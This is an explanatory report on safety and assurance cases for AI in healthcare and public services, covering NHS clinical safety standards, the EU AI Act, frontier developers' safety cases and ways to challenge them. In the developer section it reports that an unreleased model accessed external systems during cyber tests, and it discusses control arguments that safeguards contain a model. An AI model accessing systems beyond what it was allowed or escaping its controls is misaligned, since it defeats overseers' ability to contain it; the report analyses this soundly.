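England's health service already divides safety assessment between supplier and user. The standard DCB0129 requires the manufacturer of a health IT system to assess the system's clinical risks, and DCB0160 requires a similar assessment from the organisation that uses it. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025) explains that the manufacturer can reuse its safety case for every customer, while each hospital has to write one for its own circumstances. A clinical safety officer, a clinician with training in digital safety, carries out the assessment. According to NHS guidance, a manufacturer that has followed ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, must still meet DCB0129 wherever it applies.

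Hospitals and family doctors now have to apply these standards to ambient scribes, AI tools that listen to a consultation and draft the notes or a letter. One risk is that a scribe records a patient's hypothetical remark as a confirmed diagnosis. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells each organisation to obtain the supplier's safety case, then prepare its own, along with a hazard log and a monitoring plan. The organisation must also collect and analyse its monitoring data independently of the manufacturer, and confirm that the tool works for people with different accents. These requirements also apply to pilot projects, which may last no more than four months. NHS England keeps a register of suppliers, but suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete.

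In July 2026, the medicines regulator clarified which scribes count as medical devices. NHS England's letter *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026) explains that products that support diagnosis or treatment are medical devices, but some products intended only to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review are not. An update could therefore change a product's legal status. The letter tells hospital boards to secure contractual rights to monitor performance, audit compliance and manage changes, including when the AI model is updated. The clinical safety standards apply whether or not the product is a medical device.

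Compliance has been poor. Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025 and identified 14,747 deployments of digital health technology. Of the deployments with assurance data, about 17% had both safety cases, 13% had one and 70% had neither. The counts rely on the organisations' own records, which may be incomplete. Three hospital trusts reported using only three digital products each. The study covers all digital technology, not just AI, and measures whether the documents exist without assessing harm to patients.

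NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* says that health and care bodies must "have regard to" the current versions. This is weaker than a mandatory duty to comply, although Oskrochi and colleagues call the standards legal requirements. New laws allow future versions to require compliance, including by IT suppliers. In 11 focus groups held for the review, participants wanted the requirements to remain mandatory but found the standards inadequate for AI and enforcement too weak. NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* invited comments on both standards until 11 September 2026.

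### The EU AI Act

The ambulance study protocol distinguishes arguments about risk from arguments about compliance. Those making a risk argument must show that they have understood and dealt with every relevant risk. Those making a compliance argument show that they followed specified technical standards and infer that the system is safe. A clinical safety case usually relies on a risk argument, while the EU's AI Act relies more on compliance, although it also requires providers to manage risks.

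The Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions and design the system so that people can oversee it, including by overriding its output or stopping it. An institution that uses the system must follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

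These duties were due to apply from August 2026 to uses such as judging benefit claims. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even then, an accuracy figure in the instructions will be the supplier's evidence. If that figure is 98%, the benefits office will still have to find out which of its own claimants the system is likely to misjudge.

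### Safety cases at AI developers

Developers of the most advanced models use safety cases, or consider using them, for the different purpose of arguing that releasing a model won't contribute to severe harm, such as large cyberattacks. Barrett and colleagues describe three kinds of argument. A developer can argue that the model cannot cause the harm (inability), that it could but safeguards will prevent it (control), or that it could but can be trusted not to (trustworthiness).

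The inability case they examined rests on two claims, that the model would give no real help to attackers who use conventional methods and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. Such arguments fail as models improve. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI was tightening its internal controls after an unreleased model accessed external systems during cyber tests. A developer in that position can no longer argue from inability and needs a control argument, which claims that its controls contain the model. An escape of this kind would be a rebutting defeater for that claim.

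Aircraft and car makers have standards that specify how much assurance a given level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues found no equivalent for advanced AI, so developers decide for themselves how much assurance is enough. Some of what they publish is closer to a compliance argument than to an assurance case. For example, OpenAI (2026) released a framework in May that explains how its practices match a Californian law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

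Barrett and colleagues also propose asking a panel of language models to estimate the probabilities in a safety case. Other people could repeat the procedure, which is hard to do with human experts, but they might only reproduce errors that the models share.

A benefits office cannot learn from any of this whether a model reads payslips correctly. A developer could have an excellent assurance case covering cyber misuse for a model that gets one claim in 50 seriously wrong.

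### Paperwork in place of safety

Bloomfield and Rushby consider complacency and confirmation bias the main hazards in assurance. The people who write a case usually want the system to go ahead, so they look for evidence in its favour and stop when they have enough.

The best-known example is the Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers in the design. Those involved had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, so the case became a paperwork exercise. He recommended shorter cases, written by the people responsible for the aircraft instead of by outside contractors.

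One remedy, recommended by Barrett and colleagues, is to give people outside the developer the explicit job of finding flaws in the case. Another is to have a separate team write a counter-case arguing that the top claim is false. This is easier than defending the claim, because the team needs only one strong defeater.

In the benefits office example, a welfare charity could write the counter-case. It might point out that employers sometimes report the same wrong pay figure on the payslip and to the tax authority. The AI reads the payslip correctly, the guard finds that the two figures agree, and the claimant still receives the wrong award. This refutes the side-claim that every wrong decision starts with a mistake by the AI. If such errors seriously affect one claim in 2,000, they cause 150 wrong decisions a year, five times as many as the target allows. None of the 300 planted errors could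 have revealed this problem, because the office planted them in the AI's figures, not in the tax records. The office could ask claimants to confirm the income figure before deciding their claims.

Challengers need access to the evidence and enough standing that managers listen to them. In Robodebt, government lawyers raised a doubt that proved correct, but the proposal to Cabinet left it out. A published assurance case with a list of open defeaters would have made the doubt harder to leave out, though officials willing to misdescribe the scheme could also have misdescribed the case.

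A case also needs expiry conditions, so that nobody relies on it after the facts have changed. The office's case might lapse after a year, or earlier if the model changes, the benefit rules change, or the audit raises an alarm. The office would then have to renew the affected claims in the case or return the work to caseworkers.

Bloomfield and Rushby warn that excessive caution also does harm, because it leads to long cases full of unnecessary evidence and even to the rejection of good systems. The caseworkers get 3% of claims seriously wrong, and nobody asks for an assurance case for them. The effort should therefore depend on how much harm a wrong decision to deploy would do and how easily the office could reverse it. A page may be enough for the drafting assistant. For the claims system, Bloomfield and Rushby would add a short statement of why the evaluators accepted the case and under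 what conditions people may rely on the system.

### Whether assurance cases prevent failures

Direct evidence that assurance cases reduce failures is scarce. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in 2020 that such cases had worked well for traditional safety-critical systems but were working poorly for systems driven by machine learning. The successes they reported for their own improved method came from training courses and research projects, not from a comparison of accident rates. Barrett and colleagues found that working through doubts about a safety case can improve the case, but this finding does not show that the system becomes safer.

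Civil aviation has an excellent safety record, but assurance cases alone cannot explain it, because the industry also investigates incidents thoroughly, trains its pilots and repairs faults across whole fleets. The Nimrod crash is evidence both for and against assurance cases. The aircraft had a safety case, but Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful one would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss. This is one expert's judgement about a single accident, made with hindsight.

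Because compliance in England is uneven, researchers could compare harm to patients per use of the same product in hospitals with and without their own safety case. They would have to audit patient records to find the harm, because hospitals that write careful safety cases may also report more of their incidents. In a stronger study, researchers would help a random selection of hospitals write their cases first and compare them with the hospitals still waiting for help.
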